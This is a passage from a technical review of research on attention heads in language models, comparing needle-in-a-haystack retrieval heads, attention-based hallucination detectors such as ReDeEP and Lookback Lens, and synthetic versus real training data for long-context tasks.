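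A more direct experiment would be to mask heads found with needle tests, have the model write answers and summaries, and have people annotate them for hallucinations. Masking random heads from the same layers would serve as a control. Wu and colleagues masked needle heads but scored the outputs automatically, as did Gema and colleagues in their summarization tests. Sun and colleagues had human labels, but for responses that models wrote with no heads masked.

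### Whether the heads read the right passage

The most important disagreement between needle tests and *ReDeEP* is where the failure occurs. When models hallucinated in needle tests, Wu and colleagues saw the retrieval heads attending mainly to the first tokens of the prompt rather than the needle. In *ReDeEP*, Sun and colleagues found that attention had reached the relevant part of the document in 77.5% of cases. They conclude that the model usually loses the information later, while it generates the response.

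They took RAGTruth examples in which Llama-2-7B-chat had hallucinated and divided each document into short segments. For each hallucinated passage, they averaged the attention scores within every segment and selected the segment with the highest average. They then gave GPT-4o the document, the question, the response, the hallucinated passage, its type and the reason for the label, and asked whether the selected segment could be evidence of a conflict in the response. GPT-4o answered yes in 77.5% of cases.

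This method leaves several other explanations open. Some segment always has the highest average, and the documents are short and mostly relevant to the request. In RAGTruth's question answering, for example, all three passages relate to the question. A segment chosen at random might also pass quite often, and Sun and colleagues do not report how often. GPT-4o could see the whole document while judging the segment, and its instructions were worded as if there were a conflict. The result is also not specific to copying heads, because the description refers to the attention module as a whole.

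The question put to GPT-4o also suits only some hallucinations. A contradiction conflicts with a specific passage in the document, but if the response adds baseless information, the more common error in RAGTruth, there may be no passage that the heads should have read.

A head can attend to the right segment but to the wrong words within it. In RAGTruth's ultrasound example, the same sentence contains both the correct range of weeks and the one the model wrongly gave. The sentence has about 130 characters, so it would fit within one of the segments of up to 256 characters that Sun and colleagues use for their detector. A head that attended to the wrong range would therefore pass the check, although the error would be a wrong extraction rather than a loss of information.

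The preprint by Sun and colleagues presented the 77.5% as the share of cases in which heads attend to "the correct information". The conference version describes that information more cautiously, as supporting the conflict, and adds a second check. Sun and colleagues took truthful answers that other models had given to the same questions, excluded cases with above-average parametric knowledge scores, and asked GPT-4o whether the selected segment included relevant information found in the truthful answer. It did in 65.2% of cases.

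This check doesn't depend on finding a conflict, so it comes closer to testing whether the heads attended to the text they needed. But it is easy to pass, because a truthful overview of a restaurant mentions many things, and a segment about any of them could count. Even so, in 34.8% of cases, the selected segment contained nothing relevant. Sun and colleagues treat inattention as the less common cause of hallucination, but on these figures it would still be frequent.

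The two findings may not contradict each other, because the studies treat the first token differently. Wu and colleagues compared all positions in the prompt, while Sun and colleagues compared only segments of the document. A head might give 97% of its attention to the first token, 2% to the relevant sentence of the document, and 1% to the rest. The needle tests would count this head as attending to the first token, while *ReDeEP* would count it as attending to the relevant sentence.

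Such a head would give the relevant sentence too little attention to pass on much of its information, so it would hardly affect the answer. The information would then seem to have been lost after the head found it. The external context score has the same problem, since it also covers only document tokens and doesn't measure how much attention they receive.

Both accounts may also be correct for their own tests. A needle is one sentence in as many as 50,000 tokens, so failing to find it is a likely error. RAGTruth's documents are much shorter, so finding the relevant part should rarely be the main difficulty. If this explains the difference, needle tests reveal a kind of failure that matters less in everyday use with short documents.

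Sun and colleagues suggest that copy-suppression heads may cancel what the copying heads retrieve. They didn't test this, and feed-forward networks could have the same effect. Researchers could help decide between the explanations by measuring, on the hallucinated passages, what share of their attention copying heads give to the first token and how much each head adds to the logit of the correct word. If the heads add a lot and the model still writes something else, other components must be overriding them.

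### Detecting hallucinations

The practical purpose of *ReDeEP* is to detect hallucinations from the two scores. For a token $t$, the detector calculates

$$H(t) = \alpha \sum_{l \in F} P^l_t \; - \; \beta \sum_{(l,h) \in A} E^{l,h}_t$$

where $F$ is a set of feed-forward networks, $A$ is a set of heads, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive weights. A response's score is the average over its tokens, and a high score indicates a hallucination.

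A second version compares chunks of text. For each chunk of the response, a head's attention selects one chunk of the document, and a separate embedding model turns both chunks into vectors to measure how similar they are.

The table gives results as AUC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen hallucinated response higher than a randomly chosen truthful one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The "best rival" is the other detector with the highest reported AUC on the same data. For Llama-3-8B, the other detectors' results come from the preprint.

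| Dataset and model | By token | By chunk | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-7B | 0.733 | 0.746 | 0.729 |
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-13B | 0.818 | 0.824 | 0.809 |
| RAGTruth, Llama-3-8B | 0.752 | 0.729 | 0.709 |
| Dolly (AC), Llama-2-7B | 0.688 | 0.795 | 0.711 |
| Dolly (AC), Llama-2-13B | 0.723 | 0.842 | 0.721 |
| Dolly (AC), Llama-3-8B | 0.670 | 0.735 | 0.704 |

The better version of *ReDeEP* leads in every row, but some of the margins are small. By a standard approximation, an AUC of about 0.75 has a standard error of roughly 0.02 on RAGTruth's 450 test responses and closer to 0.05 on the 100 examples of Dolly (AC). Comparing detectors on the same responses makes the differences more reliable than these errors suggest, but a lead of 0.017 over the best rival is still small.

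The mix of tasks also affects the AUC. Given Llama-2-7B's hallucination rate on each task, a detector that used only the type of response (overview, answer or news summary) would have an AUC of about 0.69 on equal numbers of each. *ReDeEP* and the best competing method for this model score only about 0.04 to 0.06 higher. Reporting results separately for each task would show how well they detect hallucinations among responses of the same type.

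On RAGTruth, the context score, which comes from the copying heads, detected hallucinations better than the parametric score. In the token version, the context score alone gave an AUC of 0.723 with Llama-2-7B and 0.804 with Llama-2-13B, compared with 0.695 and 0.721 for the parametric score alone. On Dolly (AC), the relative contribution of the two scores varied. With Llama-3-8B in the chunk version, the parametric score alone did almost as well (0.733) as both scores together (0.735).

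These results are weaker evidence about copying than they seem. Sun and colleagues call the heads in $A$ copying heads, but they describe first ranking heads by how well each head's context score correlated with hallucination labels on validation data, then searching for the best number of heads. Heads selected this way can predict hallucinations well without copying anything. On RAGTruth, the chunk version used three heads in Llama-2-7B, nine in Llama-2-13B and two in Llama-3-8B.

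Four of the other detectors in the comparison (SelfCheckGPT, Perplexity, LN-Entropy and Energy) have identical results for Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B on both datasets and every measure. Perplexity, for example, has an AUC of 0.5091 on RAGTruth for both models. It depends on the probabilities a model assigns to its own words, so two different models would almost never give identical figures, and the results for at least one model are probably wrong. The same rows appear in both the preprint and the conference version. None of the four detectors is the best rival in any row of the table, so the main comparison would change only if their true scores were much higher.

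*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) still describes the accuracy of detectors based on a model's internal representations as limited. An AUC of 0.75 fits that description, since a detector given one truthful and one hallucinated response would rate the truthful one as more likely to be hallucinated a quarter of the time.

### Tests on another model

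*SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) extends the two-score framework with semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's possible answers differ in meaning. *InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to an independent check because it recalculates the scores in a different model and compares them with copying.

Tan and colleagues had Qwen3-0.6b, a very small model, answer questions about the financial reports of large American companies. A trained detector called LettuceDetect marked the hallucinated passages, and two language models judged each response. The researchers kept a response if at least one judge agreed with LettuceDetect, which left 1,852 of 3,000. The study used no human annotators, so it can't confirm the RAGTruth findings to the same standard.

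The main pattern recurred. All 448 heads in the model had higher context scores on truthful responses, and later feed-forward networks had higher parametric scores on hallucinated ones. Every response belonged to the same task, so a mix of tasks can't explain this result. The pattern in RAGTruth is therefore more likely to be partly real too.

Tan and colleagues found no correlation like the one in Llama-2-7B between a head's copying score and its context score. This could be because they used a much smaller model, or because they estimated copying differently, from the eigenvalues of the OV matrix without the embedding and unembedding matrices. But the heads whose context scores fall during hallucination are evidently not copying heads in every model. Tan and colleagues stopped using copying to select heads and instead trained a classifier on the scores of all heads and layers, removing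 redundant features.

The classifier had an F1 score of 74.7%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged responses that are hallucinated, with recall, the share of hallucinated responses that the classifier flags. GPT-5, a far larger model, scored 84.4% when Tan and colleagues asked it to judge the same responses.

Qwen3-0.6b was also used to check responses that GPT-4.1 mini had written. It processed the documents and the finished response, and the classifier used its internal scores. F1 was 75.4%, slightly higher than on Qwen3-0.6b's own responses. The classifier flagged 94% of the hallucinated responses, but 37% of the responses it flagged had no hallucination according to the labels.

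Tan and colleagues present scoring responses with a small model, Qwen3-0.6b, as a way to monitor larger models with little compute. Because another model wrote the responses, Qwen3-0.6b's heads cannot have caused the errors in them. If the heads' scores still help identify those errors, they must reflect how the response relates to the document, such as whether the document contains anything similar. The scores could therefore be used to detect hallucinations in Llama-2-7B's responses without showing what went wrong inside Llama-2-7B.

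### Lookback Lens and transfer between tasks

A few months before *ReDeEP*, Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tried a simpler way to detect contextual hallucinations from attention in *Lookback Lens*. *LEMON* (2026) summarizes the idea as follows: a model is more likely to be hallucinating when it attends mainly to what it has already written rather than to the input. The method does not need a copying score or a list of special heads.

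For each head, Chuang and colleagues calculate the average attention per token to the input, $A(\text{context})$, and to the response so far, $A(\text{new})$. The lookback ratio is

$$LR = \frac{A(\text{context})}{A(\text{context}) + A(\text{new})}$$

Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to an input of 500 tokens and 40% to the 20 tokens the model has written. The average attention per token is 0.0012 for the input and 0.02 for the written tokens, so the ratio is about 0.06, even though most of the attention goes to the input. The ratio's absolute value matters less than how it changes between faithful and hallucinated passages. A logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per feature, learns these changes from the ratios of all the heads.

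The ratio counts attention to the first token of the input as attention to the context, so a head that attended only to that token would have the maximum ratio of 1 without reading anything in the document. The method therefore can't distinguish heads that missed the relevant passage from heads that lost the information afterwards.

The training data came from Llama-2-7B-chat, which summarized 1,000 news articles and used supplied documents to answer 2,655 questions. GPT-4o marked the hallucinated passages. People checked 70 of the summaries and agreed with GPT-4o on 97% of them. These labels are therefore better supported than those in *InterpDetect*, though they are still mostly automatic.

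Chuang and colleagues trained the classifier on one task and tested it on the other. They used passages already separated into hallucinated and faithful ones, and also eight-token windows, which are closer to real use because nobody knows in advance where an error begins. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the model's full vectors from layer 28 of 32. The table gives the AUC on the new task.

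| Training and test task | Lookback ratios, marked passages | Layer 28, marked passages | Lookback ratios, windows | Layer 28, windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, then summaries | 0.853 | 0.836 | 0.661 | 0.577 |
| Summaries, then questions | 0.820 | 0.847 | 0.660 | 0.588 |

With marked passages, both methods transferred well, and neither was better in both directions. With windows, the lookback ratios did better, but their AUC of 0.66 was far below the 0.85 to 0.87 they reached on their training task. A classifier trained on Llama-2-7B also worked on Llama-2-13B after Chuang and colleagues fitted a mapping between the two models' heads. Its AUC on marked passages from the other task was 0.735 for summaries and 0.782 for questions, compared with about 0.84 for a classifier trained on Llama-2-13B.

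The classifier weights each head separately, so the transfer on marked passages suggests that attention in some of the same heads is informative for both questions and summaries. This doesn't show that those heads cause hallucinations, because a head's attention can change during a hallucination without the head contributing to it. Both tasks also use ordinary documents, so the result doesn't show whether those heads include the ones that copy a needle.

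## Whether synthetic and real tasks use the same heads

Researchers can test whether needle tests and realistic tasks depend on the same heads by scoring every head on both. Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2025), in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, made this comparison while studying whether synthetic data can teach a model to handle longer inputs. They started with two models built for inputs of about 8,000 tokens, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, and trained them further on inputs of 32,000 tokens. Some copies of each model were trained on real examples of a task and others on synthetic versions of it. In the main experiments, the training changed only the attention heads.

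### Three tasks and their synthetic versions

In MDQA, the simplest of the three tasks, the model answers a question from many passages, only one of which contains the answer. For MuSiQue, Zhao and colleagues used multi-hop questions that require three facts from different passages. In the third task, from Summary of a Haystack (SummHay), the model gets ten documents and a statement, and has to write the numbers of the two documents that support the statement, such as "[24][27]". The documents may paraphrase the statement heavily.

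The original SummHay benchmark asks for a list of key points with citations, but Zhao and colleagues kept only the citations, so their version doesn't involve writing a summary. The other two tasks require short answers that the model can copy. The comparison therefore covers extraction and citation but not summaries that people have annotated for hallucinations, and none of the scores measures unsupported additions the way RAGTruth does.

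The synthetic versions differ in how realistic the relevant facts are and how varied the surrounding text is. The most artificial prose versions replace the names of people and places with four-character codes and use repeated filler sentences like "The grass is green. The sky is blue." The symbolic versions contain no prose. MDQA becomes a key-value lookup, and MuSiQue becomes a chain of lookups in which one dictionary's value names the next dictionary. For SummHay, the model gets lists of random strings and has to name the two lists that contain a given string.

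The table shows F1 on the real tasks for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training data | MDQA | MuSiQue | SummHay citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Symbolic | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Best synthetic version in prose | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Real | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.81 |

Making the synthetic data more realistic didn't always help. On MDQA, Llama's F1 was at most 0.37 after training on varied, machine-written passages with real names, lower than with no further training. The best prose version used codes instead of names. On SummHay, the best version simplified the statements but surrounded them with other material on the same topic.

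Training on real data gave better results than training on any synthetic version in every column, and Zhao and colleagues draw the same conclusion for both models. However, the paper reports inconsistent F1 scores for Mistral on MuSiQue after training on real data. The score is 0.20 in the main results, below the best synthetic result of 0.23, but 0.31 in the appendix tables.

### Comparing head scores between tasks

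Zhao and colleagues used the behavioural definition of a retrieval head and a score like that of Wu and colleagues, but they counted every head that scored above zero, not just those above 0.1. Many of the heads they counted are therefore weak. On MDQA, the Llama heads on both the real and synthetic lists score only about 0.05 on average. The scores for MuSiQue and SummHay come from only about 40 examples each.

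To compare two tasks, they put each task's head scores in a list, in the same order, and calculate the cosine similarity of the lists:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_h a_h b_h}{\sqrt{\sum_h a_h^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_h b_h^2}}$$

Suppose a model has three heads with these scores:

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Task B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Task C | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

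Tasks A and B have a similarity of 1 because B uses the same heads in the same proportions, at half the strength. Tasks A and C share only head 2, so the sum of the products is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Each list has length √0.8, so the similarity is 0.16/0.8 = 0.2.

The strongest heads influence this measure the most. If two tasks shared one head with a score of 0.9, and each also used 20 heads with scores of 0.05 that the other did not use, their similarity would be 0.94 even though they shared only one of the 41 heads. A high value therefore means that the tasks share their main heads, though most of their other heads may differ.

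### Answering, citing and reading the evidence

Zhao and colleagues scored heads on SummHay in two ways. One score is for heads that copy the document numbers into the answer. The other, the insight score, is for heads that attend to the text supporting the statement. A head gets credit for an example if it picks out at least one token of that text.

The table shows the similarities between the real tasks, using models trained on real data.

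| Tasks compared | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| MDQA and MuSiQue | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| MDQA and SummHay document numbers | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| MuSiQue and SummHay document numbers | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| MDQA and SummHay supporting text | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| MuSiQue and SummHay supporting text | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| SummHay document numbers and supporting text | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The two question-answering tasks rely on much the same heads, although one requires a single fact and the other requires three. Copying a document number uses some of these heads, with more overlap in Mistral than in Llama. The heads that attend to the supporting text are mostly different.

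Each task has its own trained copy of the model, so some of the differences between tasks may come from the training. Training differences can't explain the last row, because both sets of scores there come from the same model doing the same task. The heads that read the evidence are concentrated in the middle layers, while the copying heads occur throughout the last two-thirds of the model. The insight score is a different kind of measure, which may lower the similarities somewhat, but with a value of 0.08 the strongest heads can overlap only slightly.

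If a model uses heads like SummHay's insight heads to find a passage that it then paraphrases, a needle test would miss most of those heads.

It is less clear why copying a document number differs from copying a name. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the heads may depend on the kind of reasoning or on the variety of tokens, but leave the question open. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* offers some evidence that what is retrieved matters. The researchers inserted a six-digit number into a video, either as speech or as on-screen text, and asked the model for it. They scored heads by how much attention the question gave to the evidence. In eight models, 69% to 83% of the top heads were the same for speech and on-screen text. The scores matched less well between spoken digits and pictures of natural objects or scenes.

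Average scores also hide changes in which heads the model uses during an answer. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, a small neural network used the model's last internal vector to predict which heads were copying at that step, with an F1 of 0.80 to 0.86. That vector also determines the next token, so the heads in use seem closely tied to what the model is about to write. Even if two tasks have similar averages, the model could use different heads to copy a date than to copy a place name.

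### Real and synthetic versions of the same task

For most synthetic versions, the head scores had a cosine similarity above 0.66 with those for the real task. This was higher than the similarity between SummHay citation and the other real tasks in Llama. The exceptions were the symbolic versions of MuSiQue and SummHay. The key-value lookup for MDQA was above 0.66, so looking up a number in a dictionary seems to use many of the same heads as finding an answer in a passage.

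For Llama on MuSiQue, Zhao and colleagues found 129 heads with a score above zero and an F1 of 0.45 after training on real data. Training on sentences with real names and repetitive filler produced 112 such heads and an F1 of 0.41. With codes instead of names, there were 74 such heads and F1 was 0.34. The main text describes this last dataset as symbolic and gives an F1 of 0.33, but the appendix shows that it still contains sentences. The purely symbolic chain of lookups produced 100 such heads and an F1 of 0.32.

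About 85 of the 112 heads in one synthetic list and 61 of the 74 in the other are also among the 129 from real data, whereas random lists of the same sizes would share about 14 and 9. Llama trained on synthetic data thus mostly used a subset of the heads it used when trained on real data, although this was less true on MDQA and SummHay. In Mistral, several synthetic versions produced more scoring heads than the real data did.

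The lists may be shorter because the training examples are less varied, not necessarily because the text is artificial. Zhao and colleagues also trained Llama on real MuSiQue questions that covered only some kinds of relation between people, places and things. They found just 55 heads, 53 of which were on the full list, and F1 was again 0.32.

To test whether the overlap predicts success, Zhao and colleagues calculated what share of the real task's heads appeared on each synthetic list, then compared this share with F1 on the real task. The table gives Spearman's rank correlations, including those from a second experiment in which they trained all of Llama, not only the attention heads.

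| Real task | Llama, heads trained | Llama, all parts trained | Mistral, heads trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDQA | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| MuSiQue | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| SummHay citation | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.82 |

The perfect correlation comes from only five synthetic datasets, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. The pattern for Llama also changed in the second experiment, but the similarities between real tasks hardly did (0.85 for MDQA and MuSiQue, 0.16 for MDQA and SummHay's supporting text). The finding that different tasks use different heads is therefore better supported than the finding that overlap predicts F1.

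### Moving head outputs between models

If a model trained on synthetic data uses many of the right heads, something else must explain its lower scores. Zhao and colleagues investigated this with activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal activity with activity from another run. They ran the same example through a model trained on real data and one trained on synthetic data. They copied the outputs of selected heads from the first model into the second at every prompt token, then let the second model write its answer without further patching.

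They tried this with heads on both models' lists, heads only on the real-data list, and random heads, using the same number each time. The table shows F1 for some of the Llama results.

| Synthetic training data | Unpatched | Shared heads | Real-data list only | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDQA, key-value lookup | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| MDQA, real names and repeated filler | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
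| MuSiQue, codes and repeated filler | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| MuSiQue, chained lookup | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| SummHay, symbolic lists | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| SummHay, simplified statements on one topic | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The clearest result is for key-value lookup, where patching 71 shared heads raised F1 by 25 points, while patching other heads made little difference. The model trained on lookup already used these heads, but their outputs on real passages were much less useful than those in the other model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training changes what earlier layers pass to the heads, so that the heads work on dictionaries but not on real passages.

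On this basis, they call the right heads necessary but not sufficient. The best evidence that the heads are not sufficient is again the model trained on key-value lookup. About 87% of its 116 heads were on the real-data list, but its F1 on MDQA was 0.48, compared with 0.83 after training on real data. As evidence that the heads are necessary, they cite the low F1 of models whose head scores differ from those for the real task, and a masking experiment in which removing the highest-scoring heads did more damage than removing random ones. The masking experiment is more direct evidence, because the overlap barely predicted F1 on MDQA.

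The patching results are less consistent than the lookup example suggests. Shared heads gave the best patched score in 11 of 17 comparisons for Llama, with one tie. In one MDQA setting, random heads raised F1 by 29 points, far more than the shared heads did. When the researchers trained all parts of Llama, shared heads lost their advantage, doing best in six settings while heads only on the real-data list did best in seven. Patching the shared heads after training on chained lookups lowered F1 on MuSiQue from 0.37 to 0.10.

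The patch also stops at the end of the prompt, while the retrieval score measures copying as the model writes. The patch can affect how the model writes the first token of the answer and what information it has gathered by then, but not the heads' outputs at later tokens. This matters less for short answers. Still, a higher F1 shows that the transplanted outputs contain something useful, but it doesn't show that the heads improved the answer by copying. Quirke similarly distinguishes moving general information about a prompt from moving a specific operation.

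### Why key-value training helped in an earlier study

The weak results for symbolic data seem to conflict with Xiong, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2024), who reported in *From Artificial Needles to Real Haystacks* that training on key-value lookup improves real question answering. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, one of the models that Zhao and colleagues later used, on 350 lookup tasks. Each task contained 85 small dictionaries of numbers and was about 3,900 tokens long. GPT-3.5 Turbo could already do these tasks almost perfectly, so they trained it on 150 harder ones, in which each key was a group of numbers, some of which also appeared in other keys.

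Both models then did better on MDQA with 20 documents. Before lookup training, GPT-3.5 Turbo had trouble with answers in the middle of the input. The training raised its accuracy by 10.5% when the answer was in the tenth document. Lookup training worked better than training on a similar amount of MDQA data. It also improved accuracy on true-or-false questions that require combining two sentences from a text of up to 3,000 tokens.

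In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the same kind of lookup data raised Mistral's F1 on MDQA only from 0.12 to 0.16, while real data raised it to 0.64. They point out that the earlier study used inputs of 4,000 tokens instead of 32,000 and fewer training examples. A model learning to handle inputs beyond its original limit may need more than practice at lookup. But length alone doesn't convincingly explain the difference, because Xiong and colleagues also trained a later Mistral model on lookups of up to 24,000 tokens and saw a clear improvement on MDQA with 120 documents.

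The irrelevant passages probably matter more. In the main tests by Xiong and colleagues, the 19 other documents were unrelated to the question. Zhao and colleagues lengthened MDQA with passages found by a search system, and such passages tend to be related to the question. When Xiong and colleagues tried documents that a search system had picked for relevance but that didn't contain the answer, lookup training no longer significantly improved Mistral.

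This makes sense because a lookup task trains the model to find an exact match for a key among entries that clearly don't match. Finding the only passage that mentions the subject of a question is a similar problem. But when twenty passages mention the subject, the model has to work out which one answers the question, and a dictionary of random numbers gives it no practice at that. In ordinary RAG, the search step usually returns several passages that mention the subject.

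The scoring may also widen the gap. Xiong and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the right words, but F1 penalizes extra words, so a correct two-word answer inside a ten-word sentence would score 0.33. Training on real MDQA examples teaches the model to keep its answers short as well as to find them, while lookup training may not teach it to be brief. Some of the gain from real data could therefore come from shorter answers.

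Xiong and colleagues also claim that lookup training, unlike training on other long-context data, does not encourage hallucinations. Their evidence is that Mistral's TriviaQA score stayed at about 48% after lookup training, while training on needle-in-a-haystack examples lowered it to 41%. But they use TriviaQA to test what a model knows. A model can keep its knowledge and still add unsupported claims to a summary, so these scores are not evidence about contextual hallucination.

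### Eight tasks from company filings

In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks* (2026), Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues tested how much different tasks rely on the same heads. They built eight fact-extraction tasks from 10-K filings, the annual reports that American companies submit to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they ranked the heads by a query-focused score, a behavioural measure based on attention from the question to the relevant text. They then removed the top heads for one task and measured accuracy on all eight.

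Within each model, removing the heads found with one task also hurt performance on the others, so the model doesn't seem to have a separate set of heads for each kind of fact.

The results were much less consistent between models. The researchers compared the damage from removing each task's heads in one model with the damage from removing the same task's heads in another, after adjusting for the number of heads removed. The R² values, which measure the share of the variation in one set of results that the other can account for, were between 0.02 and 0.15. These correspond to correlations of only about 0.14 to 0.39 in size. If removing the heads found with questions about a company's auditor did the most damage in one model, that would be little help in predicting which task's heads matter most in another.

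Task vulnerability was more consistent across models, with R² between 0.18 and 0.59. Some facts are apparently harder to extract without these heads in any model, perhaps because they are harder to guess or to find by other means. But all these values are imprecise because they come from only eight tasks.

Anand and colleagues also restored the original outputs of the removed heads, which recovered much of the lost probability of the correct answer, and in some cases nearly all of it. Restoring low-ranked heads, random heads, or other heads from the same layers did not. Anand and colleagues conclude that the removed heads carry information about the answer. In Quirke's terms, restoring the outputs is ablation reversal, which alone doesn't establish what the outputs contain.

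### Whether the two studies conflict

The broad transfer in company filings is consistent with the low similarities that Zhao and colleagues found between some tasks. All eight filing tasks ask the model to find a fact and write it down, as do MDQA and MuSiQue, which had similarities of 0.84 and 0.87, so broad transfer among them is expected. Zhao and colleagues found the low similarities when they compared extraction with citation, and especially with reading a passage that supports a paraphrased statement. Anand and colleagues did not test either of those tasks.

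The weak correspondence between models is also consistent with the earlier results, because Zhao and colleagues compared tasks within each model. The amount of sharing varied between their two models. The extraction task and the task of copying document numbers had a similarity of 0.44 in Llama and 0.74 in Mistral. A list of heads that works for two tasks in one model may therefore not work for both in another.

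Broad transfer may also occur because the removed heads have a general function that most tasks need. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* found signs of this with heads that retrieved the six-digit number in both speech and on-screen text. Removing 14 of them from one model and 10 from another lowered scores on questions about long documents by 5.8 and 10.0 points more than removing random heads from the same layers. On a test of mathematics with images, the corresponding losses were 22.3 and 12.2 points. Heads found with an artificial test can therefore affect performance on real documents without being specific to them.

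Summaries could depend on extraction heads for names and figures, on heads like SummHay's insight heads for the meaning of a passage, and on general heads for much else. Such a mixture would fit the XSum results of Gema and colleagues, in which needle heads had a weaker and less specific effect than on NQ-Swap. Researchers could test this by removing the heads found with one filing task from a model, having it summarize the same filings, and asking annotators to mark wrong figures separately from unsupported additions. If the extraction heads mainly supply facts, removing them should increase wrong figures more than unsupported additions.

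## Finding heads that paraphrase or serve natural questions

Under the copying rule of Wu and colleagues, a head gets no credit for finding the right sentence if the model rewords it. Four newer scores do not require the attended word to match the written one. Each changes the text used to find heads, the quantity measured, or both.

### Attention from the question to the passage

In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues changed both. They measure attention while the model reads the question, which comes after the documents in the prompt. The model doesn't have to write anything. For a head $h$, a question $q$ and the relevant passages $D^*$, the score is

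$$\text{QR}_h(q) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{i \in q} \sum_{j \in D^*} a_{ij}$$

The score adds up a head's attention from each question token to all tokens in the relevant passages, then averages these sums over the question's tokens and finally over the examples. If a question had three tokens and the head gave the relevant passages 60%, 30% and 0% of its attention from them, the head would score 0.3 on that question.

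To compute the score, the experimenter needs to know which passages are relevant but doesn't need to know the answer, so the score also works for questions whose answers reword the source. However, like the copying rule, it doesn't measure what the head writes. Anand and colleagues used such a score in their study of company filings.

Zhang and colleagues calculated the score from just 70 questions in LongMemEval, a benchmark about long chat histories. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing the top 32 query-focused heads made the model fail needle tests almost completely. Removing the top 32 heads by the original score did much less damage, even though needle tests had identified those heads.

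A likely reason is that a model has to locate the needle before copying it, and its copying heads can replace one another more easily than the heads that locate the text can. The copying rule would miss the heads that locate the text, as it misses the lookup heads of Bick and colleagues.

### Finding the passage and using it

Zhang and colleagues also used these heads as a search tool. They added up the attention that each passage received from 16 heads, subtracted what it received when the question was just "N/A", and gave the model only the highest-scoring passages. They tested this on other LongMemEval questions, which require several facts, and on CLIPPER, in which a model checks claims about whole books. The inputs had 90,000 to 120,000 tokens. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method improved performance by more than 10% on both tests compared with supplying the full text.

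The CLIPPER results for other models fit the view of Sun and colleagues that a model can attend to the right part of a document and still fail to use it. When the system selected five chapters per claim, the heads of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct found 94.6% of the relevant chapters, and those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct found 98.2%. But the small model's accuracy on the claims was 24.4%, compared with 74.1% for the large one. The small model did slightly better with the whole book (25.2%).

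### Whether the text or the rule was the problem

Because the query-focused score also works on needle tests, Zhang and colleagues could separate the effect of the new score from the effect of natural text. The table shows how well sets of 16 heads, each set chosen in a different way, rank passages. BEIR is a collection of search tasks, scored by how near the top the relevant documents appear. The LongMemEval figures give the percentage of relevant passages found.

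| Score, and text used to choose the heads | BEIR, Llama-3.1-8B | BEIR, Qwen2.5-7B | LongMemEval, Llama-3.1-8B | LongMemEval, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying rule, needle tests | 43.4 | 27.4 | 81.5 | 70.7 |
| Query-focused, needle tests | 46.8 | 30.9 | 83.4 | 79.7 |
| Query-focused, web search questions | 47.5 | 31.9 | 83.9 | 80.2 |
| Query-focused, LongMemEval | 47.1 | 32.1 | 85.6 | 83.2 |

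On BEIR, changing the score while keeping the needle tests added about 3.5 points in both models, and switching to natural text added at most 1.2 more. Natural text helped more on LongMemEval, but mainly when the examples came from LongMemEval itself. The copying rule therefore seems to be a bigger problem than the artificial text.

This comparison favours the new score, though, because the researchers rank passages by attention from the question, which is also how they chose the heads. The text might matter more if they measured the faithfulness of a written answer instead.

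### Penalizing attention to the wrong passage

A head can attend strongly to the relevant passage and even more strongly to an irrelevant one. The query-focused score doesn't penalize this. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads Improve Attention-Based Re-ranking*, therefore compare the passages with one another. If $s^+$ is the attention that a head gives the relevant passage, measured from the question as before, and $s^-_k$ is its attention to irrelevant passage $k$, the head's score is

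$$\frac{e^{s^+/t}}{e^{s^+/t} + \sum_k e^{s^-_k/t}}$$

The temperature $t$ controls how much small differences in attention matter. Suppose there are only two passages and $t$ is 0.1. Head A gives 0.3 of its attention to the relevant passage and 0.5 to the irrelevant one, while head B gives them 0.2 and 0.02. The query-focused score ranks A first, but the contrastive score ranks B first, with 0.86 against 0.12 for A.

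The irrelevant passages in these tests are hard to rule out. For each of 1,000 web search questions, Tran and colleagues added 49 passages that a search system had rated as similar to the question. They selected the eight heads with the highest average score and called them CoRe heads. They also ran the query-focused method on the same data, so any difference between the two lists of heads comes from the scoring.

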